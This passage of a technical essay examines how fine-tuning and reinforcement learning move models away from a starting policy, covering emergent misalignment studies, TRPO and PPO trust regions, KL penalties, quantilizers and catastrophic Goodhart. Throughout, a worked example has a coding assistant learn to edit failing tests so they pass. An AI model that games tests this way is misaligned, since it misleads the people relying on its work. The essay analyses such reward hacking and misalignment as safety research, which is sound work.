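Rao and colleagues also question how easily the misalignment goes away. At first, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed enough to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Their results therefore cast doubt on the sharp transition and the rapid recovery, but confirm that a rank-1 adapter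 can cause misalignment.

### When a larger change does less harm

Drake and Eberstadt used adapters of different ranks to train a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on the insecure code. The table gives the share of all responses that were misaligned and the share that were coherent.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned | Coherent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 93% |

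Training all the weights on the same data produced misaligned responses only about 0.3% of the time, although it changed the model's internal activations 1.75 times as much as the rank-1 adapter did. Greater distance from the starting model went with less harm in this case. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow habit of writing insecure code, so training strengthens a general "misaligned persona" that the model already contains. With more capacity, they suggest, the model can learn the habit separately from that persona.

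The pattern does not always hold. In models of 7 and 14 billion weights, the insecure code produced misalignment rates of about 2% or less at every rank. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its responses were misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong runs that learned the training data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

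Researchers disagree about whether a single internal direction is responsible for the misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt found such a direction in their models, and removing it from one misaligned model cut the rate of misalignment from 21% to 10%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared directions across datasets. In one model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was only −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. This fits poorly with the idea that any harmful data activates a single evil persona.

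### Where the misalignment spreads

Li and colleagues found that the spread of misalignment was largely predictable from the starting model. They took 822 prompts that left room for a harmful answer and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the starting model's internal activations. After training, closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the models before training. One would expect this if, as in the single layer above, training has the largest side effects on inputs that the network represents similarly to the training prompts.

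Format also affects misalignment rates, which fell by an average of 52.5% when Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated a prompt's topic from its task by training models on harmful examples from 12 combinations of topic (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarisation). Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. A developer who tested such a model only on other tasks could therefore miss much of the change.

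Misalignment rates of a few per cent need careful interpretation. *Position* (2026) reports misalignment in 5.88% of coherent answers after fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences, and in 4.52% after fine-tuning on scatological ones. Neither dataset was malicious, yet these rates are similar to the 4.01% found in an earlier experiment with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of questions, and that a loss of ability can look like a change in values. A low overall rate can also hide a large shift in one behaviour.

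Training that corrects misalignment seems to generalise more evenly than training that causes it. When Askin and colleagues retrained their misaligned models on good examples from a single combination of topic and task, misalignment usually fell to nearly zero on a broad set of prompts, whichever task had caused it. Like the original training, the retraining changed behaviour that its data did not cover.

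## What the trust region in TRPO and PPO limits

Much of the optimism in the LessWrong post about the burning building rests on trust-region methods, which limit changes in action probabilities rather than in weights. These methods keep each new policy close enough to the previous one that data from the previous policy is still a reasonable guide to how the new one will perform.

### Why data from the previous policy misleads

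Each round of reinforcement learning updates the policy using a batch of actions that the policy took. Once the policy has changed, the batch is a record of how an older policy behaved.

Programs usually judge an action by its advantage, A(s, a). This is the reward to expect after taking action a in state s, minus the reward to expect if the previous policy chooses as usual. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far. The paper that introduced TRPO, by Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), starts from an exact formula for the expected reward η of a new policy π:

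η(π) = η(π_old) + Σ_s ρ_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A(s, a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and ρ_π(s) measures how often the new policy reaches that state. The program cannot compute ρ_π(s) from its batch, which contains only states that the previous policy reached. TRPO therefore uses the previous policy's frequencies:

L(π) = η(π_old) + Σ_s ρ_old(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A(s, a)

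The surrogate objective L and η have the same value and slope when the new policy equals the previous one, so a small enough step that raises L also raises η. The slope does not determine how small the step must be.

Suppose a coding assistant can make two edits to a program. Either edit alone scores 1 point, but the two together break the program and score −10. The previous policy almost never makes either edit, so its data contain hardly any cases of both, and each edit has an advantage of about 1. If a new policy makes each edit independently with probability p, the surrogate predicts a gain of 2p. The true gain is 2p(1 − p) − 10p², or 2p − 12p². At p = 0.01, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.02, and the true gain is about 0.019. At p = 0.5, it predicts a gain of 1, but the new policy loses 2.

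The error grows with p² because it arises only when the new policy departs from the previous one twice in the same task. The surrogate accounts for the first departure but not for how it changes the value of the second.

### The improvement bound

The TRPO paper turns this observation into a guarantee. It measures the difference between two policies in a state by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The square of this distance never exceeds the KL divergence, which gives the bound

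η(π) ≥ L(π) − C · max_s KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)), where C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)².

A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The KL term is the divergence at the state where the two policies differ most.

When the new policy equals the previous one, the right-hand side equals η(π_old). Any policy that raises the right-hand side above that value therefore has a higher expected reward than the previous policy. If the program maximises the right-hand side at every update, expected reward never falls.

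The guarantee is too conservative to use directly, because applying its penalty would make the steps tiny. With γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.01 subtracts 396 from the right-hand side, almost four times the largest possible gain in the surrogate.

TRPO replaces the penalty with a constraint. It maximises L(π) among policies whose KL divergence from the previous policy is at most δ, which was 0.01 in the original experiments. Enforcing the limit in every state would be impractical, so TRPO limits the average divergence over the states the previous policy visited. On a pole-balancing problem simple enough to test both versions, enforcing the limit in every state made learning somewhat slower but otherwise had a similar effect.

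These compromises weaken the guarantee. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows that limiting the average divergence still bounds how much expected reward can fall in one update, but some fall is possible. The theory also assumes exact advantages, but implementations estimate them from samples.

Averaging also allows large changes in rare situations. Suppose a coding assistant meets a failing test in 1% of the states it visits, and edits the test in 1% of those states. If its behaviour everywhere else stays the same, an average limit of 0.01 nats permits a divergence of 1 nat in the states with a failing test. A single update could raise how often it edits the test in those states from 1% to about 65%.

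### PPO's clip

TRPO's constraint makes each update expensive to compute. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a simpler method, PPO, that needs only ordinary gradient steps. It uses the ratio between an action's new and previous probabilities:

r = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

PPO maximises the average, over the sampled actions, of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ).

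The clip function replaces any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε and any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε. A common choice for ε is 0.2, which keeps the clipped ratio between 0.8 and 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Effect of this sample on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 1.2 | Raises the action's probability |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | None |
| Negative | Above 0.8 | Lowers the action's probability |
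| Negative | Below 0.8 | None |

If an action had a probability of 10% and turned out well, the sample raises that probability until it reaches 12%. Beyond that point the objective is flat, so the sample contributes no gradient. If the action turned out badly, the sample lowers the probability until it reaches 8%.

Taking the minimum makes the clip one-sided, so it removes only the incentive to move the ratio further out of the range in the direction the sample favours. If other samples in the batch push a good action's ratio down to 0.5, which is outside the range, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the good action's own sample still raises its probability. Likewise, the sample for a bad action whose ratio has risen to 1.5 still lowers that action's probability.

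PPO needs a limit on policy change because it makes several passes over the same batch, and the data represent the current policy less accurately with each pass. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task.

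Language-model training relies heavily on the same clipping. GRPO, the method behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), estimates advantages differently from PPO but also samples from the previous policy and clips the ratio. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat GRPO as a variant of PPO in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

### How permitted changes compound

At the end of each round, PPO copies the new weights over the old ones and computes the next round's ratios relative to them. TRPO updates the reference point for its KL constraint in the same way. After the first round, the starting model appears in neither objective. Some developers add a separate penalty for distance from a frozen model.

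Newer methods often change how the program limits an update but still measure the update from the previous policy. *TROLL* (2025) replaces the clip with a calculation that moves each token's probabilities back into a region around the previous policy. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates TRPO's bound for language models with automatically checked rewards, and it also measures from the previous policy. The trust regions in the history of training methods in the LessWrong post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* do not measure distance from a known good base.

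Suppose a policy controls a motor by drawing a number from a bell curve with a variance of 1. If an update moves the mean by d and leaves the variance alone, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is d²/2. With δ = 0.01, each update can move the mean by up to √0.02, or about 0.14. After 100 updates of that size in the same direction, the mean has moved by 14.1, and the divergence from the starting policy is 14.1²/2 = 100 nats. The divergences of the individual updates add up to 1 nat. The starting policy would produce a number as high as the new mean about once in 10⁴⁵ draws.

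If each update goes up or down at random, the typical distance after 100 updates is 1.4, and the expected divergence from the start is 1 nat. In general, n updates at the limit produce a divergence of n²δ if they all go in the same direction, and nδ on average if their directions are random. The trust region is the same in both cases, and the reward determines whether successive updates go in the same direction.

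A choice between two actions changes just as easily. If the coding assistant edits 1% of failing tests and each update may shift the probabilities of that choice by a KL divergence of up to 0.01 nats, about 20 updates can raise the rate to 99%.

The TRPO paper includes an example of this kind of accumulation. Policies learned to play Atari games from screen images over 500 rounds of training, with δ = 0.01 limiting the average change per round to 0.01 nats. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, random play scored −20.4 and a human expert −3.0. The trained policies reached 20.9, so they went from losing nearly every point to winning nearly every point.

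PPO's clip allows an action's probability to grow exponentially over successive updates. Suppose a whole answer counts as a single action, starts with a probability of 0.1%, and is sampled often enough for the policy to reinforce it. If its probability grows by the full factor of 1.2 at each update, it passes 50% after 35 updates.

| Updates | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.6% |
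| 20 | 3.8% |
| 30 | 24% |
| 37 | 85% |

The 38th update can bring the answer's probability close to 1. Under the same assumptions, an answer that starts at one in a billion would take 114 updates, far fewer than the thousands in a long training run.

Language-model training usually clips each token separately, so the probability of a whole answer can grow faster than this. If the 0.1% answer depends on three token choices, each with a probability of 10%, all three probabilities can grow by a factor of 1.2 in the same update. The answer can then become nearly certain in 13 updates.

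*BandPO* (2026) points out that the change a fixed clip allows is proportional to the action's previous probability. If the upper limit is 1.2 times that probability, a token at 0.1% can rise by only 0.02 percentage points before its own sample stops raising it further, which slows the early growth of rare behaviour. The limit has no effect on a token above about 83%, because 1.2 times its probability exceeds 100%.

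Real updates often stay well below these limits, and they don't all move the policy in the same direction. The examples show how much drift the objectives permit, not how much a typical run produces.

### Why the clip is not a hard limit

The clip can also fail to keep a single update small. The LessWrong post credits PPO with stability guarantees that prevent large updates, but OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a teaching page, explains that the standard version has no constraint. The clip removes the incentive to move further from the old policy, but the new policy can still end up too far away.

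At the start of a round, the new policy equals the previous one and every ratio is 1. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the clip therefore has no effect on the first gradient step. The size of that step depends on the gradient and the optimizer, and it can move the policy well outside the clipping range.

Once a ratio is outside the range, its sample stops pushing it further out but does not pull it back. Gradients from similar samples can still push the ratio further, and so can an optimizer that carries forward earlier gradients. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) examined a million samples from standard test tasks and found the conditions for a further push in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. With an upper limit of 1.2, some ratios still rose above 4 on almost all the tasks.

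The clip also depends only on the probability of the sampled action. Suppose the coding assistant repairs the program 50% of the time, asks the user for help 49% of the time and edits the test 1% of the time, and that in this batch it repaired the program. An update could leave repairing at 50%, reduce asking for help to zero and raise test-editing to 50%. The ratio for the sampled action would be exactly 1, so its clip would stay inactive, although the KL divergence from the previous policy to the new one would be infinite. Wang and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever a policy has at least three actions. If the batch also contained a request for help in the same state, the clip could act on that sample, but a language model producing long answers rarely reaches exactly the same text twice.

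Qi and colleagues compare two changes to show why this matters for language models. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, the ratio is 100 and the clip blocks any further increase. If another token's probability falls from 99% to 80%, the ratio is 0.81 and the clip has no effect, even though the fall shifts 19 percentage points of probability and the rise shifts only about 1. With all other tokens grouped together in each case, the KL divergence is about 0.18 nats for the fall and 0.01 for the rise.

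For the assistant that tries to repair programs 99% of the time, an update on a failed repair could lower that rate to 79% and stay within the clip's range. If all the lost probability went to test-editing, its rate would rise from 1% to 21% in one update.

Despite these gaps, the average change is often small. Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot with well-tuned versions of PPO and found that the largest ratios consistently exceeded the clip's limit, but the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed low. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) reports low average divergence on eight simulated control tasks even without the clip, provided the learning rate was small. In such cases, the learning rate provides much of the restraint that one might credit to the clip.

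In language-model experiments by Qi and colleagues, a small learning rate did not keep training stable without a trust region. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, using a learning rate of about 0.000001. Even with identical weights, the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities. In runs without a trust region, this mismatch grew until performance collapsed. In runs that limited an estimate of the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, training stayed stable and the model solved nearly all the problems.

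The collapse was caused by at most 0.5% of the updates to individual tokens, those in which training penalised a token and its probability fell by more than 50 percentage points. Blocking these updates was enough to prevent the collapse. The average size of the updates can therefore be a poor guide to the most damaging ones.

Some versions of PPO can enforce tighter limits. OpenAI's version stops taking gradient steps on a batch when the average KL divergence passes a threshold, typically 0.01 or 0.05. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) proposes replacing the clip with early stopping. Wang and colleagues add a term that pulls back a policy that has moved outside the limit. In the next round, all three approaches still measure the limit from the new policy.

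A better trust region may even increase drift over a whole run. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, the runs without one collapsed, while the constrained runs kept learning. By preventing collapse, the trust region lets a developer train for longer, so the policy has more updates to move away from the starting model.

### Why long outputs weaken the guarantee

TRPO's bound depends on how many steps a task contains, because changing an early action alters the states that follow, and the policy may behave differently in each of them. The factor (1 − γ)² in the denominator of C reflects this. Language-model training usually gives one reward for a complete answer and does not discount it, so γ is 1 and C becomes infinite.

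Researchers have therefore derived versions of the bound for answers of a fixed maximum length T. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that the classical argument limits the surrogate's error to

T(T − 1) × the largest KL divergence at any token.

With answers of 4,096 tokens and a largest divergence of only 0.0001 nats, the bound is 1,677. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so the bound can't be used to tell whether an update helps.

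Li and colleagues also prove tighter bounds. One grows with T^1.5 instead of T² and reduces the limit to 35.0. At the same per-token divergence, this bound falls below 1, the highest possible reward, only for answers shorter than about 380 tokens. For it to fall below 1 at 4,096 tokens, the largest per-token divergence would have to be below about 0.000003 nats. Another bound uses the divergence of the whole answer and gives 8.2 if that divergence is 0.01 nats. Li and colleagues describe their results as the first meaningful guarantees for long answers, but 8.2 is still more than eight times the highest possible reward.

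These are worst-case limits. Reward can still rise when the bound is useless, and language models often improve under updates that no theorem covers. But without a useful bound, developers who expect an update to a long-answer model to work are relying on experience, not on TRPO's proof.

The dependence on the largest divergence also matters for safety, because a policy could change what it does in a rare and dangerous situation while its average divergence stays very small. If a context occurs in one answer out of 10,000, and an update changes the policy by 1 nat there and nowhere else, the average divergence of a whole answer is 0.0001 nats. Li and colleagues prove that no limit on this average can guarantee a limit on the largest change.

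They discard an entire answer from the update if the divergence at any of its tokens is too large. The resulting guarantee requires the limit to hold in every context the policy could reach, including contexts that never appear in the batch. They suggest treating a rate of more than 70% of answers kept as reasonable evidence that it does, though this is weak evidence about very rare contexts. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead sets tighter limits on early tokens and a budget for the change accumulated so far in the answer.

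### What counts as an improvement

Even a perfect guarantee would apply only to η, the expected value of the reward the program measures. The proof holds for any reward function, whether or not it matches what the designer wanted.

Suppose the reward is 1 when all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The coding assistant's repairs succeed 60% of the time, while editing the test always works. If the assistant edits the test 1% of the time and attempts a repair otherwise, the expected reward is 0.604, so editing has an advantage of 0.396 and repairing has an advantage of −0.004. A shift towards test-editing would therefore be an improvement under TRPO's bound. The trust region would make this reward hacking steadier but no less likely, and the measured reward would rise at every update as test-editing went from 1% to 99%.

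Small changes in probability provide some protection that doesn't depend on the reward. The rate of any behaviour can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of whole answers, which is at most √(KL/2). If the KL divergence between those distributions is 0.01 nats, the rate of any behaviour changes by at most about 7 percentage points. This is the optimists' best argument from trust regions, because the limit applies even to behaviours nobody thought to measure.

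The limit again weakens as responses get longer. An average of 0.0001 nats per token comes to 0.41 nats over 4,096 tokens, which allows a change of up to 45 percentage points. The limit also applies only to the mix of prompts on which the program measured the divergence, so it doesn't directly limit how much the policy has changed on different problems that users bring later.

### Inspecting a policy between updates

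Small updates also give people time to notice a problem. An Outcome Pump goes straight to its solution, but a policy in training passes through many intermediate versions that developers can save, test and compare. OpenAI's teaching code saves the current policy every ten rounds by default. If a saved version behaves badly, developers can stop the run or return to an earlier one.

In the example of the answer that starts at 0.1% of outputs, a team that tested 500 outputs after ten updates would have about a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. If the team ran the same test after 20 updates, it would almost certainly see the answer several times. The answer would still make up less than 4% of outputs, and the team could change the reward before the answer made up most of them.

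This protection works only if the tests include the right situations and reviewers recognise the behaviour as a problem. A policy that changes only on rare prompts could pass every check. The timing of the tests matters too, because at the same rate of growth, an answer that takes 20 updates to reach a probability of 4% reaches 85% after only 17 more. A team that tested every 50 updates might see nothing unusual at the start and find at the next check that the policy almost always gives that answer.

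## What a penalty tied to the starting model limits

Developers can limit drift over a whole run by adding a penalty for distance from a reference policy, usually the starting model. The trust regions in TRPO and PPO do not limit this total drift. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), the usual reasons for adding the penalty are to keep the text coherent, preserve what the model already knows, and make errors in the reward harder to exploit.

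### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, training with the penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

r(y) is the reward for a whole answer y, E_π is the average over the answers that π produces, and π_ref is the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly divergence from π_ref is penalized. With β = 0.1, each extra nat of divergence must raise the average reward by at least 0.1 to offset the penalty.

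Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, finds the best policy by turning the whole objective into a single divergence. The first step is to define the policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. With this in place of the reward, the objective becomes

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

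The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference" because it is the original distribution with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

### A cap on what any answer can gain

If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, the formula implies that no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An answer that the reference policy would never give keeps a probability of zero. The cap holds however long training runs, because the formula does not depend on the number of updates. It also applies to whole classes of answers, including kinds of misbehaviour nobody has thought of. If the starting model does something once in a trillion answers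 to a prompt, the optimal policy does it at most about twice in 100 million.

How much the penalty helps depends on what else earns a high reward. Suppose the coding assistant that edits 1% of failing tests gets a reward of 1 when the tests pass and 0 otherwise. On a bug that its repairs fix 60% of the time, the optimum for β = 0.1 raises test-editing only to about 1.7%, because successful repairs earn the same reward and grow by the same factor. On a bug it cannot fix, edited tests are the only answers that pass, and their share rises from 1% to 99.6%. If the starting model had edited the test only once in a billion attempts, the share would rise to just 0.002%. The penalty is therefore good at keeping extremely rare behaviour rare, but it offers little protection against reward hacking that the starting model already does occasionally.

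The cap also depends heavily on β, and developers of reasoning models have used very small values. *DeepSeek-R1* reports training one 32-billion-weight model with β = 0.001. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes long training runs at NVIDIA with β = 0.0001. With a reward range of 1, the caps are e¹⁰⁰⁰ (435 digits) and e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ (4,343 digits). Both runs used GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is at most about 0.5, so the division enlarges the rewards and makes the penalty even weaker relative to them.

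### Quantilization

Quantilizers, an older proposal in AI safety, have a similar cap. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them in 2015 as a safer alternative to systems that look for the single best-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things people normally do, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

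With q = 1%, the quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action in the top 1% by 100 and never takes the others. No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q, so the expected amount of any harm can rise by at most the same factor. If actions from the trusted distribution crash the market once in a million times, the quantilizer's actions crash it at most once in 10,000. The quantilizer's divergence from the trusted distribution is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats for q = 1%.

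Unlike a quantilizer's cap, the cap from a KL penalty depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward at β = 0.1 would raise it from 22,000 to 485 million. The tilted policy also keeps favouring higher rewards, including those that are high only by mistake, whereas a quantilizer ignores differences in reward among the actions above its cut-off.

Both methods are only as safe as the distribution they start from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) identifies a weakness in starting from a language model, which is a learned approximation of human writers. The paper sums up the principle behind the usual penalty as "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". But an imitator that is unsure what a trusted person would do has to assign some probability to things that person would never do, and reinforcement learning can increase that probability.

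The paper's alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which gives low probability to anything the person *might* never do. If the imitator is cautious enough, a penalty based on it is at least as strict as one based on the person's true behaviour. But the imitator might rule out every action, so the system would need to be able to ask a human for help.

### What a given amount of divergence buys

Some developers set a target for the divergence instead of fixing β. According to Lambert, the first work to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models did this. After each update, the program raised β if the divergence was above the target and lowered it if the divergence was below, by up to 2% each time. How much this limits training depends on what a policy can do at a given divergence.

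Training makes an event certain with the least divergence from the starting model if it keeps only the answers in which the event happens, in their original proportions. If the event had probability p, each of these answers becomes 1/p times as likely, and the divergence is ln(1/p). That is 4.6 nats for an event with a probability of 1% and 13.8 nats for one in a million. An average of 0.01 nats per token over an answer of 2,000 tokens, or 20 nats in total, is enough to make certain an event that happens in about one in 500 million of the starting model's answers.

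Whether the optimal policy would diverge from the starting model by 20 nats depends on the penalty coefficient β. At β = 0.1, the penalty for that divergence is 2 units of reward, which is more than any answer can gain when rewards run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.001, it is 0.02. More generally, the divergence at the optimum cannot exceed the reward range divided by β, which is 10 nats in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

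Making a rare event occasional requires a much smaller divergence from the starting model than making it certain. Raising an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% takes only 0.15 nats, or less than 0.0001 per token over 2,000 tokens. If the event is serious, a 1% rate could still be disastrous.

Fine-tuning can also erode safety training at divergences that are common in practice. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained five models of different sizes to behave safely, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics at various learning rates and without a KL penalty. Most runs ended within 0.3 nats per token of the safety-trained model. Safety scores fell as the divergence grew, though larger models held up better, and at around 0.3 nats helpfulness had nearly collapsed too. A penalty could have kept the divergence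 lower, but to protect safety, developers would have to keep it well below the level that ordinary fine-tuning reaches.

To guard against this, Sabbaghi and colleagues prepare the starting model in advance, by training it to keep a high reward across all the policies within a chosen divergence of it. For small divergences ρ, this is roughly the same as maximising

average reward − √(2ρ × variance of the reward).

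A model that scores well on average but sometimes fails badly does worse under this rule, because a small shift towards its failures would incur little penalty.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The cap of exp(R/β) disappears when rewards have no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, splitting the measured reward into an answer's true utility and an error. They prove that if the reference policy's rewards have a heavy tail, some policy can reach any average reward with arbitrarily little divergence from the reference policy. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

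The proof picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of all answers that score above it to c/t, for some constant c. These answers alone contribute at least c to the average reward. The divergence is approximately

(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(reward > t)].

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold t, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as t rises. The table shows this for c = 10, with the chance of a reward above t set to 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^−t in the light-tailed case.

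| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | Cost with a heavy tail | Cost with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the reference policy in all but one answer in 100,000, and that answer has an extremely high score. If the heavy tail comes from the error and the true utility has a light tail, the average utility stays about where it was before training. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Replacing action probabilities with occupancy measures, as Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, does not remove the problem if the penalty is still a KL divergence.

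Kwa and colleagues also prove that if utility and error are independent and both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy's average utility rise without limit.

The bad result requires an unbounded reward, so it does not apply to a test that gives 0 or 1. It also proves only that such policies exist, and training may never find one. When the researchers sampled tens of thousands of texts and scored them with two public reward models, most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best text from this search in 1% of its outputs would diverge from its starting model by about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

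Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good outcome, however, because error and true quality are probably not independent in practice. In one counterexample from the paper, the errors average zero at every level of quality but affect only middling answers, so selecting for extremely high scores mostly picks middling answers that the reward overrates. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why true quality fell in earlier experiments as training raised the measured reward. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of training on imperfect human-preference rewards.

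Developers can prevent the catastrophic case by limiting the reward, but the limit can introduce another error. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a trading system with limited rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the limit, however large.

### What the program actually penalises

These results assume that training follows the stated objective. A program cannot add up the divergence over every possible answer, so it estimates the divergence from the answers it samples. Shah and colleagues show that several common ways of using the estimate produce the wrong gradient. The simplest estimate is the logarithm of the ratio between a token's probabilities under the new policy and the reference. Subtracting this estimate from the reward gives the correct gradient, but putting it directly into the loss, which the program minimises, gives a gradient that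 averages zero, so the penalty doesn't pull the policy towards the reference.

GRPO's usual version uses a different estimate in the loss. The formula that Shah and colleagues derive implies that this estimate's average gradient at each token is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. This divergence mostly penalises a policy for making the reference policy's behaviour less likely, and penalises new behaviour only lightly. If a policy does something 1% of the time that the reference would never do, the penalty is about 0.01 nats, whereas the intended penalty would be infinite.

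The swapped penalty also loses the exponential cap. In the earlier example of a bug that the coding assistant cannot fix, β is 0.1 and the starting rate is one edited test in a billion. If the choice between editing and repairing is a single action, the optimal policy under the swapped penalty edits the test 90% of the time, compared with 0.002% under the intended one. Training might never reach that policy, because the reward can't reinforce editing until the model has edited a test. In that case, the initial rarity of editing would be what keeps it from spreading, and the penalty would contribute little.

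Shah and colleagues compared the versions by training models with 7 and 8 billion weights on competition mathematics. The version with the correct gradient gave the best results on both mathematics and other tasks. GRPO's incorrect version was stable, but other incorrect versions made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

### Moving the reference

The penalty limits drift from the starting model only while the starting model remains the reference. Some developers periodically replace the frozen copy with the current policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out what this does to the optimum. If the first round of training converges, it multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), apart from rescaling. The second round starts from the result and multiplies by exp(r/β)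 again. After m rounds,

π_m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(m·r(y)/β) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/(β/m)).

Training for m rounds with penalty β reaches the same optimum as a single run with a penalty of β/m tied to the original model. So ten rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at 0.01, and the cap rises from e¹⁰ to e¹⁰⁰. The table applies the formula, with the correct penalty and β = 0.1, to the bug that the coding assistant cannot fix.

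| Starting rate of test-editing | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 33% | 99.99% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000002% | 0.05% | 91% |

Two resets are enough to turn a one-in-a-trillion behaviour into the usual one, even though each round stays within its own cap. The same happens when successive rounds use different rewards, as long as they all favour the behaviour.

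Some published methods routinely reset the reference policy during training. The 32-billion-weight run in *DeepSeek-R1* replaced its reference policy every 400 steps. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, also use a changing reference and describe this as standard practice in policy-gradient methods.

*Scaling Up RL* explains why developers might want to do this. The NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-weight model that could already write out its reasoning, and they kept a small penalty to make training more stable and stop the model's outputs from becoming too uniform. As training went on, however, the penalty came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. This happened even with β at 0.0001, so a coefficient that allows enormous drift at the optimum can evidently still slow training in practice.

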